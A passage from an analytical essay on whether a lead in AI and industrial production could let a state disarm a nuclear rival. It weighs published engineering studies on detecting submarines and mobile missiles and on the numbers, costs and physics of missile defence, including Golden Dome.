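Value added is probably the best guide to industry as a whole, but steel and robots matter more for building ships and factories quickly. America's allies would close much of the gap with China. But the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed about 130,000 robots in 2025, and China installed 2.7 times as many.

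China may also grow faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes 10 to 12 months in China, or six to nine at best, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies can narrow the gap by converting existing car plants, which takes six to ten months. If China's output doubled every year and America's every two years, a two-year American lead would give the United States one doubling before China started, and China would make up that doubling within two more years. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that authoritarian states might grow faster because they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules. Davidson and MacAskill ask in their podcast whether such a state could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance.

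Even without that advantage, Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. American AI might instruct workers in German factories, for example, and the robots they built would be in Germany. The American government could ban its AI companies from selling their services to foreign factories, but the companies would lose much of their income, and perhaps lose their customers to Chinese competitors.

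China's main weakness is computing power, because its factories would need chips for the AI systems that run their robots. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip (plausibly 36,000 to 141,000). They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with sales data to estimate the number of chips. The site has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will grow to only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

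China has enough electricity for AI but too few good chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's rapid construction of power supplies as a way to narrow the gap in AI. But American export controls keep Huawei from using the best chipmaking equipment. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, and that Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Chinese companies also use chips from other makers, so the gap between the countries may be smaller.

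How much this matters depends on how many workers or robots one chip can direct, which nobody knows. If an H100 could direct ten, the Inner Mongolia site could direct 810,000 and Colossus 2 more than 11 million. If it could direct a thousand, the Inner Mongolia site alone could direct 81 million, and China would run short of robots long before it ran short of chips. Binder finds that growth hardly slows when robots and chips cost ten times as much, which also helps China as long as it can get enough chips at the higher price.

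The United States therefore looks unlikely to win through mass production alone if industry doubles about once a year. It would need a lead of several years, its allies' factories, or a Chinese chip shortage severe enough to keep robots idle. China could more easily win through mass production if it obtained similar AI soon after the United States did and had enough chips to run it. Either country would still have to overcome the other's nuclear weapons, and the loser of a production race could use its own growing industry to build more of them.

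## Engineering studies of finding submarines and mobile missiles

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to find its hidden weapons, which are mainly missiles on submarines and trucks. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) estimates that American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific to hide in. Russia and China keep theirs nearer home in "bastions", waters that their own ships and aircraft can defend. Each country's bastions cover about 3 million square kilometres.

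Eli Sanchez, a researcher at MIT, concludes in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026) that a serious threat to submarines' ability to stay hidden is highly unlikely in the coming decades. But Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a country with a large enough lead in AI could, in two to four years, build a system for finding them using satellites, underwater drones and better software.

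In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez made order-of-magnitude estimates of how much quantum sensors, AI, satellites, advanced sonar and lasers could help find ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). Sanchez concludes that quantum sensors and advanced sonar don't address what currently limits detection, and that satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances. Only AI that analyses passive sonar helps, and the published results suggest gradual improvement rather than a revolution.

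A forecast about "the coming decades" is less useful if superintelligence can do decades of research in a few years, so the reasons each sensor falls short matter more than the forecast. A sensor may fail because physics weakens the signal too much, because background noise hides it, or because nobody can afford enough sensors. Cheaper production solves only the last of these problems.

### Listening

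Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Where sound spreads freely in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of distance, so if a submarine becomes 100 times quieter, a microphone has to be ten times closer to hear it. The same is true if the sea becomes 100 times noisier. Stefanick says the noise in the deep South China Sea varies by about that much between winter and summer.

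Some layers of the deep ocean trap sound and carry it long distances. During the Cold War, the United States used this effect to detect Soviet submarines hundreds of miles away with microphones on the seabed. Submarines are much quieter now. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage into the Pacific. The study estimated that a large seabed array could detect a slow Chinese submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres. A smaller array towed behind a ship could detect it at only 1 to 6 kilometres.

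Better computation can extend these ranges. A pump hums steadily while much of the background noise fluctuates at random, so averaging 100 times as much data can reveal a hum about ten times fainter, which roughly triples the range. AI could also learn the usual sounds of a stretch of sea and recognise fishing boats more reliably. But the ocean keeps changing how sound travels, which limits how long averaging helps. No algorithm can recover information that never reached the microphone. Stefanick notes that published neural networks still perform worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise.

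False alarms limit the search too. If a system makes a million decisions an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in every 10,000 decisions, it raises 100 false alarms an hour. Its operators can set a stricter threshold for detection, but it will then miss more real submarines. Better algorithms improve this trade-off without removing it.

Submarines may also be getting harder to hear. Simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming shortens sonar ranges in most of the areas studied. Stefanick reports that shipping has recently raised noise in the Barents Sea, one of Russia's bastions, about tenfold per decade. A tenfold increase is enough to cut sonar range to a third if sound spreads freely.

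Active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts its range at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres. Because the sound has to travel both ways, the echo's strength falls with about the fourth power of distance, so doubling the range takes about 16 times the power. The submarine can also hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, so active sonar suits a country defending its own bastion better than an attacker who needs to stay hidden.

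### Magnetic fields

A steel submarine distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion falls with the cube of distance, so it is 1,000 times weaker ten times further away. Stefanick puts the detection range of existing instruments at about one kilometre. An instrument 1,000 times more sensitive would therefore reach only about ten kilometres.

Pimpale says China developed a superconducting detector in 2017 that could find submarines six kilometres away. Such a detector would have to be 216 times as sensitive as one with a range of one kilometre. Stefanick mentions the same range only as something that "some claim".

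Natural magnetic fields at sea also make submarines harder to detect. Salt water conducts electricity, so waves moving through the Earth's field create small magnetic fields, and rocks and solar storms add more. If this background is a tenth as strong as the submarine's signal at one kilometre, the two become equal at about 2.2 kilometres. Beyond that distance, even a perfect instrument would mostly measure the background.

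Computation can remove some of the background noise. Two instruments a few metres apart record almost the same solar disturbance, so subtracting one reading from the other cancels it. The subtraction also cancels much of the submarine's signal. The remaining signal falls with the fourth power of distance, so making the instruments 1,000 times more sensitive increases their range only 5.6 times.

Submarines can also carry electromagnets that cancel their magnetic fields. In *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection*, Lisman (2019) describes these as 99 percent effective. A detector with a six-kilometre range would then have to come within 1.3 kilometres of the submarine.

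The think tank CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* predicts that the first country to make quantum sensors work in the field will eliminate the advantage of submarines. It also says that the sensors pick up vibration and electrical noise from the ships and aircraft carrying them, and that most prototypes are too fragile for combat. Engineers may well make the sensors sturdier, but the cube law and the noise of the sea would remain, so Sanchez's low opinion of these sensors looks right for searching an ocean. They could still help an attacker who already knows roughly where a submarine is.

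Pimpale's most speculative idea is to detect neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and that no shield can stop. Nearly all of them also pass through detectors unnoticed. He estimates that a reactor may emit 10¹⁸ a second. At that rate, a 50,000-tonne water tank 100 kilometres from the submarine would register about one of its neutrinos every six weeks. Pimpale hopes that quantum effects could make detectors vastly smaller, but says that nobody knows whether this is physically possible. This idea might therefore depend on new physics, unlike the rest of his plan.

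### Looking for wakes

Submarines also disturb the water, and radar satellites can map the sea surface at night and through cloud. According to an article from City St George's, a London university, such satellites can detect the subtle ripples and temperature changes that submarines cause. Pimpale writes that even a slow submarine hundreds of metres down leaves a wake that aircraft or satellites can detect.

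The technical literature doesn't support this for a slow, deep submarine. A moving submarine raises a low hump of water above it. In Lisman's example, a large American submarine 100 metres down, moving at 10 metres a second (about 19 knots), raises the surface by 1.6 centimetres. The height grows roughly with the square of speed, so at 5 knots the hump would be about a millimetre high, while ordinary sea waves are often more than a metre high.

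The V-shaped wake weakens even faster as a submarine goes deeper. Waves that keep pace with a submarine at 5 knots are about four metres from crest to crest, and the motion beneath a wave becomes about 500 times weaker for each wavelength of depth. A submarine 100 metres down is about 24 wavelengths below the surface, so it makes practically no such waves. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) also concludes that a submarine at this speed and depth makes no detectable surface waves. A fast, shallow submarine can make waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, but a satellite could detect these only if its operators already knew where to look, because its images are about ten times coarser when it scans large areas.

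Submarines can also leave a trace by mixing layers of water with different temperatures and salt levels. The disturbance can spread to the surface some distance behind the submarine. Stefanick accepts that radar can detect such effects in some conditions, but he cites a Chinese simulation in which the chance of detection fell dramatically when the submarine was slow or deep, or the wind was strong. Adding satellites would produce more images without making the trace stronger in any of them.

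Pimpale's argument is stronger for shallow bastions. The Yellow Sea, one of China's bastions, is at most 140 metres deep, so a submarine there can't get far from the surface. But many ships cross it and leave their own wakes. Stefanick expects radar to help the defenders more, since they can fly aircraft over their own waters to look for hostile submarines, which may have to move faster than the submarines they are hunting.

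### Lasers

Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, can look below the surface. Water absorbs and scatters light exponentially. Suppose a blue-green beam loses about 4 percent of its strength per metre, as it might in fairly clear ocean water:

| Submarine's depth | Share of light that survives the trip down and back |
|---|---|
| 100 metres | 1 part in 3,000 |
| 200 metres | 1 part in 9 million |
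| 500 metres | 1 part in 240 quadrillion |

Pimpale says lidar can find submarines down to 200 metres and that China is developing a system that reaches 500. A laser ten times as powerful would reach only 29 metres deeper, so going from 200 to 500 metres would take about 26 billion times as much light, or 160,000 times as much if the water were twice as clear.

Lisman gives the same two figures. He bases the 200 metres on a US Navy programme that uses helicopters to look for mines near the surface. The 500 metres is a projection from China's Guanlan project, which Stefanick describes as an ocean science mission. Neither figure shows that a satellite can see a submarine at those depths.

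Searching this way would also take many lasers. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine three times as it passed overhead. At one joule per pulse, that takes two kilowatts of laser light to scan a single thin line. If lines 100 metres apart were enough, one laser would cover 0.7 square kilometres a second. Scanning 10 million square kilometres of ocean once an hour would then take about 4,000 lasers overhead at all times. Since that area is 2 percent of the Earth's surface, the country would need about 200,000 lasers in orbit.

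Mass production could make those lasers affordable, but they still couldn't detect submarines through cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 percent of the time. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for a clear day. If clouds hide each of five submarines 65 percent of the time, independently of one another, the sky would be clear over all five on about two days a year. Even then, the attacker could detect only those that were shallow enough and not under sea ice.

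### Trailing submarines with drones

An attacker that can follow every submarine doesn't have to search the ocean. American attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, and a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet later said the navy had known exactly where they all were. The American submarines had the advantage of being quieter than the noisy Soviet ones, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

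Underwater drones could replace the attack submarines, but trailing is hard for a small vehicle. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but little idea of its distance, so the drone has to manoeuvre around its target to work out where it is. Doing that takes speed, which uses up energy. Submarines can stay at sea for months. Stefanick cites a Chinese calculation that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, which would take about 12 days, or 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, which would take 29 hours.

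The drones would therefore have to work as a relay, with a fresh one always near enough to take over. Nobody knows where the submarine will go, so there would have to be drones everywhere it might go. If they can signal to one another over ten kilometres, which Stefanick considers generous, covering 10 million square kilometres takes about 100,000 drones on station, plus many more under repair or in transit. Longer-lasting batteries would reduce the number of extra drones but not the 100,000 on station, because that number depends on how far the drones can communicate without being detected.

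If the drones, or fixed sensors, had to detect submarines without any prior trail, the number would depend on their detection range. On a square grid with no gaps, the requirement is:

| Range of each sensor | Sensors for a 3-million-km² bastion | Sensors for 10 million km² of open ocean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1.5 million | 5 million |
| 6 km | 42,000 | 140,000 |
| 10 km | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| 30 km | 1,700 | 5,600 |

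The number of sensors needed falls with the square of their detection range, so tripling the range through better signal processing would save as much money as making each sensor nine times cheaper. The gradual improvement in sonar that Sanchez describes could therefore matter more than it sounds, if a country could also build very large numbers of sensors.

A search needs fewer searchers if they move, but it takes longer. In Stefanick's example, ten attack submarines search a bastion for five missile submarines, each of which moves at random within its own known area. Each searcher travels at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres. The chance of having found all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180 days. Under the same assumptions, a 99 percent chance of finding all five within a day would take about 3,900 searchers. A country in the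 middle of an industrial explosion might be able to build that many drones, though it would be hard to make a small drone hear as well as a submarine with a long sonar array.

Stefanick's example also assumes that nobody interferes. In a real bastion, the defender could lay mines and use active sonar freely. A trailed submarine could also lead its pursuer past its own side's sensors, which Cold War analysts called "delousing". Stefanick argues that drones, sensors and AI will mostly help the defender, who can recharge drones at nearby bases, connect sensors to shore by cable and collect years of data on the local noise.

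The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* is less reassuring. It argues that submarines will struggle to hear small, slow drones with passive sonar and will rarely risk using active sonar, because it gives away their position. This is a serious problem for American submarines, which patrol alone in the open ocean. The best place to find them would be outside their ports, where a few hundred drones might achieve what would otherwise take 100,000. But the United States can guard those waters, and it already escorts its submarines out to sea.

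Pimpale suggests giving drones small nuclear reactors so they can stay at sea. Stefanick answers that the reactors would need so much quieting that each drone would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine. Cheap automated production would weaken that objection, but probably not quickly. Pimpale expects new submarines to take five to seven years even if AI did nearly all the design and engineering.

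### Decoys and the race to adapt

Pimpale doesn't think any single sensor will be enough. He expects software to combine weak evidence from sonar, magnetism, wakes and lasers, and much of this work suits AI. If two independent systems each raise a false alarm once in 100 cases, they will both do so only once in 10,000. But combining sensors helps only where both can detect the submarine. A magnetometer with a range of two kilometres can't confirm a faint sound from 20 kilometres away, and adding a second sensor doesn't help if neither can detect anything. Even with good sensors, the software would have the trouble matching detections that Geist describes.

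Defenders can make the evidence misleading as well as weak. The simplest decoy is an underwater loudspeaker that plays a recording of a submarine. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a more elaborate one, an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 kilometres. If a searcher meets a false contact after every five hours of searching and takes ten hours to rule it out, the search takes three times as long. An attacker with three times as many searchers could make up for that, so the contest would depend partly on whether decoys cost less than searchers, as simple ones should.

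Attackers can use the same tricks. *Fighting into the Bastions*, a Hudson Institute study by Clark and Walton, proposes using drones to jam enemy sonar or imitate American submarines so that real attack submarines can get in. A fairly weak light pointed upward could overwhelm the faint reflections that a satellite's lidar relies on, but feeding convincing false images to a radar satellite requires knowing its position very precisely.

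Other countermeasures also have drawbacks. Staying deep and slow costs almost no money, but it makes radio orders harder to receive and limits where a submarine can go. Quieter machinery needs skilled technicians to maintain it, and the benefit shrinks once a submarine is quieter than the sea around it. Guarding a bastion ties up ships, aircraft and attack submarines that the defender may want elsewhere.

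Pimpale's best argument is that an attacker could update its sensors and software every year or so, while the defender needs many years to build a new class of submarine. But the defender can order its existing submarines to go deeper, switch on electromagnets or release decoys without building new ones. It would also have some warning, since an ocean-wide network would be hard to hide. Pimpale suggests secretly adapting communications satellites such as Starlink to act as radars, but they would have to detect the same weak wakes as any other radar.

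The main obstacles to finding submarines in the deep ocean are the laws of physics and noise. More sensors would help most in the bastions and near ports, where the defender is also strongest.

### Trucks on land

Mobile missiles are much easier to see than submarines. Radar satellites can already image vehicles the size of a launcher. Russia and China keep most of their launchers in known garrisons in peacetime, so tracking matters mainly once a crisis has begun.

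Fetter and Sankaran explain that continuous tracking needs radar because cameras work only in daylight and when there is little cloud, which on average means about 30 percent of the time over land. In weather records for two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States, all four were visible at once for less than 1 percent of the year.

In 2007, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that seeing a given area 75 percent of the time, in enough detail to make out objects a metre across, would take 88 radar satellites. At about $1 billion each, they were too expensive. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million, though each can survey only about a hundredth of the area. Surveying as much area as the 88 large satellites would take about 8,800 small ones, at a cost of $44 billion to $88 billion. That is not much cheaper, but a tenfold cut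 in price would reduce the cost to $4 billion to $9 billion. The obstacle in this case is the number of sensors. Pimpale thinks the United States or China could build such a system today without any lead in AI, and expects the first launches of an American one in 2028.

An attacker could see every lorry and still not know which ones carry missiles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked exactly like an ordinary articulated lorry, at a time when hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones were on Soviet roads. Fetter and Sankaran write that an attacker could not have told them apart even with the sharpest satellite pictures. Continuous tracking would partly defeat this disguise, because the attacker could follow each lorry from its garrison. The defender would then need places where lorries could mix out of sight.

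Such places are cheap to build. A tunnel of metal mesh blocks radar, just as the mesh in a microwave oven's door keeps the microwaves in, and cloth laid over the mesh blocks cameras. Pimpale thinks a defender could cover a few hundred miles of remote road within months. He suggests the attacker could respond with satellites that detect exhaust gases seeping through the mesh. The defender could then seal and ventilate the tunnels, power the launchers by electricity, or drive other heavy trucks through as decoys. Sealed tunnels would cost far more than mesh, and an attacker might bomb the tunnels' whole length. If one warhead wrecked five kilometres, destroying a 500-kilometre network would take 100 warheads, however few launchers were inside.

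Fetter and Sankaran note that a country may never practise with all its disguises, decoys and other countermeasures in peacetime, so an attacker can't be confident that its tracking software would work in a war. The attacker would have little chance to learn from its mistakes in the days before a nuclear attack. A more capable AI could train on millions of simulated disguises, but it would still have to guess which ones the enemy had kept in reserve.

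## Engineering studies of missile defence

An attacker that can't find every submarine and mobile launcher has to shoot down the missiles they fire. The physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) write in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years without showing that any system could stop even one long-range missile in a real nuclear attack. Pimpale thinks AI could change this by making interceptors much cheaper.

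### From launch to impact

A missile takes about 40 minutes to fly the 11,000 kilometres from North Korea to Boston. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study that Lamb and Grego helped to lead, explains why it is hard to stop at every stage:

| Phase | What happens | Duration | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | The rocket engines burn | 3 to 5 minutes | Getting an interceptor there in time |
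| Midcourse | The warheads coast through space | 20 to 30 minutes | Telling warheads from decoys |
| Terminal | The warheads re-enter the atmosphere | Under a minute | Speed |

During boost, the rocket's exhaust is easy to see and the warheads are still attached, so one hit can destroy them all. But an interceptor on a ship or aircraft typically has to be fired within 500 kilometres of the intercept point and less than a minute after sensors detect the launch. Russia and China can launch from much further inland than that, so only interceptors in orbit could get close enough.

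The midcourse phase gives the defence more time, but space has no air to slow light objects, so a foil balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The rival can also hide the warhead inside a balloon. If it set off a one-megaton nuclear explosion 400 kilometres up, the defence's main tracking radars could not track objects through the resulting cloud of electrically charged gas, which would be more than 400 kilometres across.

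The only system that now protects the whole American mainland works in this phase. It has 44 interceptors and has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. As of 2021, none of those tests had included realistic decoys.

More shots can make up for poor accuracy. Lamb and Grego estimate that one Russian submarine could launch about 100 warheads. If each shot has a 55 percent chance of hitting, and the misses are independent, nine shots at each warhead give a 93 percent chance of destroying all 100. That takes 900 kill vehicles, the parts of interceptors that collide with targets. If each warhead is accompanied by ten decoys that the defence can't distinguish from it, the defence needs 9,900. But extra shots achieve little if they all miss for the same reason, such as a design flaw.

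The air strips away light decoys in the terminal phase, but only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. The warhead arrives at around 7 kilometres a second, so interceptors have to be close to whatever they protect. Such a defence could protect a command post or a single city, but covering a whole country would take a great many batteries.

Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 as evidence that missile defence can work. Many of the weapons Iran launched were slow drones and cruise missiles. About half of its 120 or so ballistic missiles failed on their own, and the defenders stopped an estimated 60 to 80 percent of the rest, according to the American Physical Society's study. These ballistic missiles flew less than half as fast as an intercontinental one. If a submarine launched 100 nuclear warheads, even a defence that stopped 80 percent would let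 20 through.

### Why so many interceptors are needed in orbit

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so it can't stay above a launch site. At any moment, most of the interceptors in an orbiting fleet are too far from a given launch site to intercept a missile fired from it.

The Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuelled North Korean missile, burns for 289 seconds. In the study's model, the defence needs 65 seconds to detect the missile and work out its course, and must hit it within 285 seconds of launch, which leaves 220 seconds for the interceptor's flight. An interceptor that accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to 4 kilometres a second can travel about 800 kilometres in that time, so it can cover a circle of about 2 million square kilometres. The interceptors' orbits in the model pass over about 360 million square kilometres,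 so on average about one interceptor in 180 is close enough. The study's minimum is 400 interceptors, partly because it requires at least one to be in reach at every moment, and satellites do not stay evenly spaced.

The Hwasong-18 uses solid fuel and burns for only about 170 seconds. The defence can fire an interceptor after 45 seconds but must hit the missile by 165 seconds, so the interceptor has 120 seconds to fly and can reach about 400 kilometres. Halving the reach cuts the area each interceptor can cover to a quarter, so the defence needs four times as many interceptors, or 1,600.

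| Missiles launched together | Interceptors if they fire automatically | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

People often quote the figure of 1,600 interceptors without its conditions. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026), for example, mentions estimates as high as 1,600 for every incoming missile. That is correct for one solid-fuel missile if the interceptors fire automatically, but four times too high for one liquid-fuel missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* correctly uses the same number for a salvo of four liquid-fuel missiles.

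Most of the study's assumptions favour the defence. It assumes that the interceptors never fail, that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and that the system need not protect Alaska or the northernmost American cities. But better-chosen orbits might cut the numbers by up to half.

The number of orbiting interceptors needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles launched together, because each interceptor can be used only once and replacements take about 200 seconds to move into position. In 1991 a Soviet submarine launched 16 missiles in under four minutes. Launches from widely separated places are easier to stop because different interceptors are within reach of each. Orbiting interceptors are therefore better suited to stopping missiles from scattered trucks, which carry one each, than from a single surviving submarine.

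### Golden Dome

FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces proposals for orbiting interceptors to a 1961 US Air Force programme. The best known is Brilliant Pebbles, which began in 1987 as a plan for about 10,000 small interceptors. The government scaled it down and then cancelled it in 1993.

President Trump revived the idea in January 2025 with the programme now called Golden Dome. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and take three years. According to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, has since raised the figure to $185 billion.

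In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system matching the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that 7,800 orbiting interceptors account for more than 60 percent of that cost, which works out to over $90 million for each place in the constellation. The full constellation could engage only ten missiles at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes the office's warning that the system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

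The two estimates may describe different systems. Hussein (2026) notes that CBO costed one illustrative design rather than the administration's own plan, which remains largely secret. Guetlein complains in NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) that outsiders simply multiply the cost of older systems. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, however, concludes from the gap that the administration isn't building what the order described. Lamb and Grego's account supports him, since they report that Golden Dome will begin with defences against a strike on American leaders or an attack by a country such as North Korea.

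Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors do not exist yet, but companies are building prototypes to fly in 2027 (Jamison, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, 2026). The program's first large-scale tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026).

### Whether AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio

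The American Physical Society's study estimates that one more missile in a salvo costs about $20 million and finds that the defence would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much to match it. This cost-exchange ratio is far worse for the defence than the ten to one in Pimpale's illustrative example. If interceptors cost a tenth as much, the ratio would fall to 100 to one.

Some of that cut may be possible without AI. The study used 2012 prices of $32 million to $54 million per tonne for hardware and launch together. SpaceX planned to build and launch its Starlink communications satellites for about $3 million per tonne. Interceptors would cost more than Starlink satellites because they need rocket motors and precise sensors. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) reports that the interceptors themselves are the main expense, so cheaper launches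 alone would not be enough.

Pimpale bases his forecast of a tenfold cut on AI doing the intellectual work. His evidence comes from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace:

| Type of spending | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 28 to 48% |
| Administration and sales | 21 to 22% |
| Building and launching | 31 to 51% |

If AI did all the research, administration and sales for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold, because the companies would still have to pay for building and launching. The actual reduction would be smaller, since the research budget also covers propellant, test facilities and hardware. To cut costs tenfold, the companies would also have to make building and launching three to five times cheaper.

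Pimpale gives several reasons to expect this. The cost of building and launching includes the salaries of manufacturing, quality and test engineers, whose work AI could partly automate. Component prices also cover intellectual work done at other companies. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Most of the rest pays for research and testing, spread over a small number of sales. Defence products cost even more because they require paperwork and staff with security clearances.

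The star tracker shows that prices can fall a long way, but engineers still have to shake, heat and freeze a device to find out whether it will survive a launch. Mass production would also achieve much of the same saving without AI. If an interceptor cost $10 billion to design, the design would add $100 million to the price of each of 100 interceptors, but only $100,000 to the price of each of 100,000. A country that orders 100,000 would therefore have to find further savings mainly in materials, machining and assembly, and those savings depend more on robots and industrial growth.

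Pimpale's longer article, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that 100,000 orbiting interceptors would cost about $20 billion. He assumes each weighs a tonne and costs $100,000 to build and another $100,000 to launch on a fully reusable rocket. For the building cost, he starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, equivalent to roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million each today, and assumes AI and mass production would cut it by a factor of 9 to 15. This is optimistic, because the starting price was a forecast for a weapon that nobody mass-produced. At Starlink's cost per tonne, the same fleet would cost $300 billion.

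Even at Pimpale's price of $200,000 per interceptor, the defence would spend more than the rival when missiles are launched together. It would need 400 more interceptors, costing $80 million, for each extra liquid-fuel missile, and 1,600 more, costing $320 million, for each extra solid-fuel missile. The rival would pay $20 million for each missile, plus the cost of a warhead and a launcher. If those raised the total to $40 million, the defence would still spend two to eight times as much as the rival.

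But $20 billion is only about 2.5 percent of annual American defence spending. A rich country could accept a bad ratio, especially if it only had to stop the few dozen missiles that survived its first strike. In that case, the total price matters more than the price of matching each new missile. Pimpale's plan therefore depends less on reversing the ratio than on whether interceptors could become that cheap.

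He also expects the cost of a ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million. But each silo currently costs about $21 million, and he doubts that AI would make silos much cheaper. With one silo per interceptor, the total would fall from $91 million to $24 million, which is less than fourfold. He suggests housing several interceptors together and putting dozens of small kill vehicles on each. Adding kill vehicles would help more, since 45 missiles with 20 each could carry the 900 needed against one submarine's warheads if there were no decoys.

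Pimpale allows three to five years to build the whole defence, but acknowledges that mass production depends on practical knowledge that AI may not be able to supply. Motor trouble, an engineering problem of this kind, has already delayed the next American ground-based interceptor by 18 months, according to Novelly (2026) in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*. Getting 100,000 tonnes into orbit would take 1,000 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. If satellites lasted five years, replacing them would take another 200 flights a year.

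### Lasers

A laser beam reaches its target almost instantly, and a laser can fire repeatedly. But because light is a wave, even a perfect beam spreads out. This diffraction limit sets the smallest spot a laser can make:

spot radius ≈ 1.22 × wavelength × distance / mirror diameter

A four-metre mirror can focus a laser beam with a wavelength of one micrometre to a spot about 0.3 metres in radius at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. That is small enough to hit a missile with a concentrated beam, so diffraction does not rule out the weapon.

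A one-megawatt laser focused on that spot would be about 2,500 times as intense as sunlight in space. If a missile fails once it has received 20 megajoules per square metre, the laser needs about six seconds to disable it. At twice the distance, the spot covers four times the area and the laser needs about 24 seconds. During that time, the laser has to stay on the same part of the missile as it accelerates.

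The American Physical Society's study describes a three-megawatt airborne laser that could disable a liquid-fuel missile from up to about 600 kilometres away, or a solid-fuel one from 300. Present lasers are not powerful enough to do this. An electric laser that Lockheed Martin built in 2023 produces 300 kilowatts continuously, a tenth of that power. The study reports wide agreement that no laser will be able to disable missiles in this way within 15 years, though that forecast does not account for superintelligence.

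A one-megawatt laser that turns a third of its electricity into light also produces two megawatts of waste heat. Radiating that heat continuously at room temperature would take more than 2,000 square metres of radiator. But destroying ten missiles at six seconds each takes only a minute of firing, and about 360 kilograms of melting ice could absorb the heat. Cooling would therefore mainly limit how often the laser could fire for that long.

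The defence would still need hundreds of lasers in orbit, because each could reach less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface. However, one laser could attack several missiles in turn, so defending against ten missiles would not require ten times as many lasers as defending against one, which is a large advantage over interceptors. Cost is a drawback, as the study cites estimates of up to $200 million for a 250-kilowatt laser.

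Pimpale thinks lasers would be more useful for identifying decoys. A short pulse would vaporise a little of an object's surface, and the escaping vapour would push the object. The same push would change the speed of a one-kilogram balloon 300 times as much as that of a 300-kilogram warhead. Identifying decoys this way takes much less energy than destroying a missile, but the defence would still need other interceptors to hit the warheads.

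### How a rival could respond

A rival's most obvious response to missile defence is to build more missiles, and launching them together makes each one more expensive to stop. The rival can also build rockets that burn out faster. If the Hwasong-18 finished its boost 40 seconds sooner, the interceptor's reach would fall from about 400 to 240 kilometres, and the defence would need about 4,500 interceptors instead of 1,600. Faster-burning rockets usually carry less, so the rival might have to give up some warheads.

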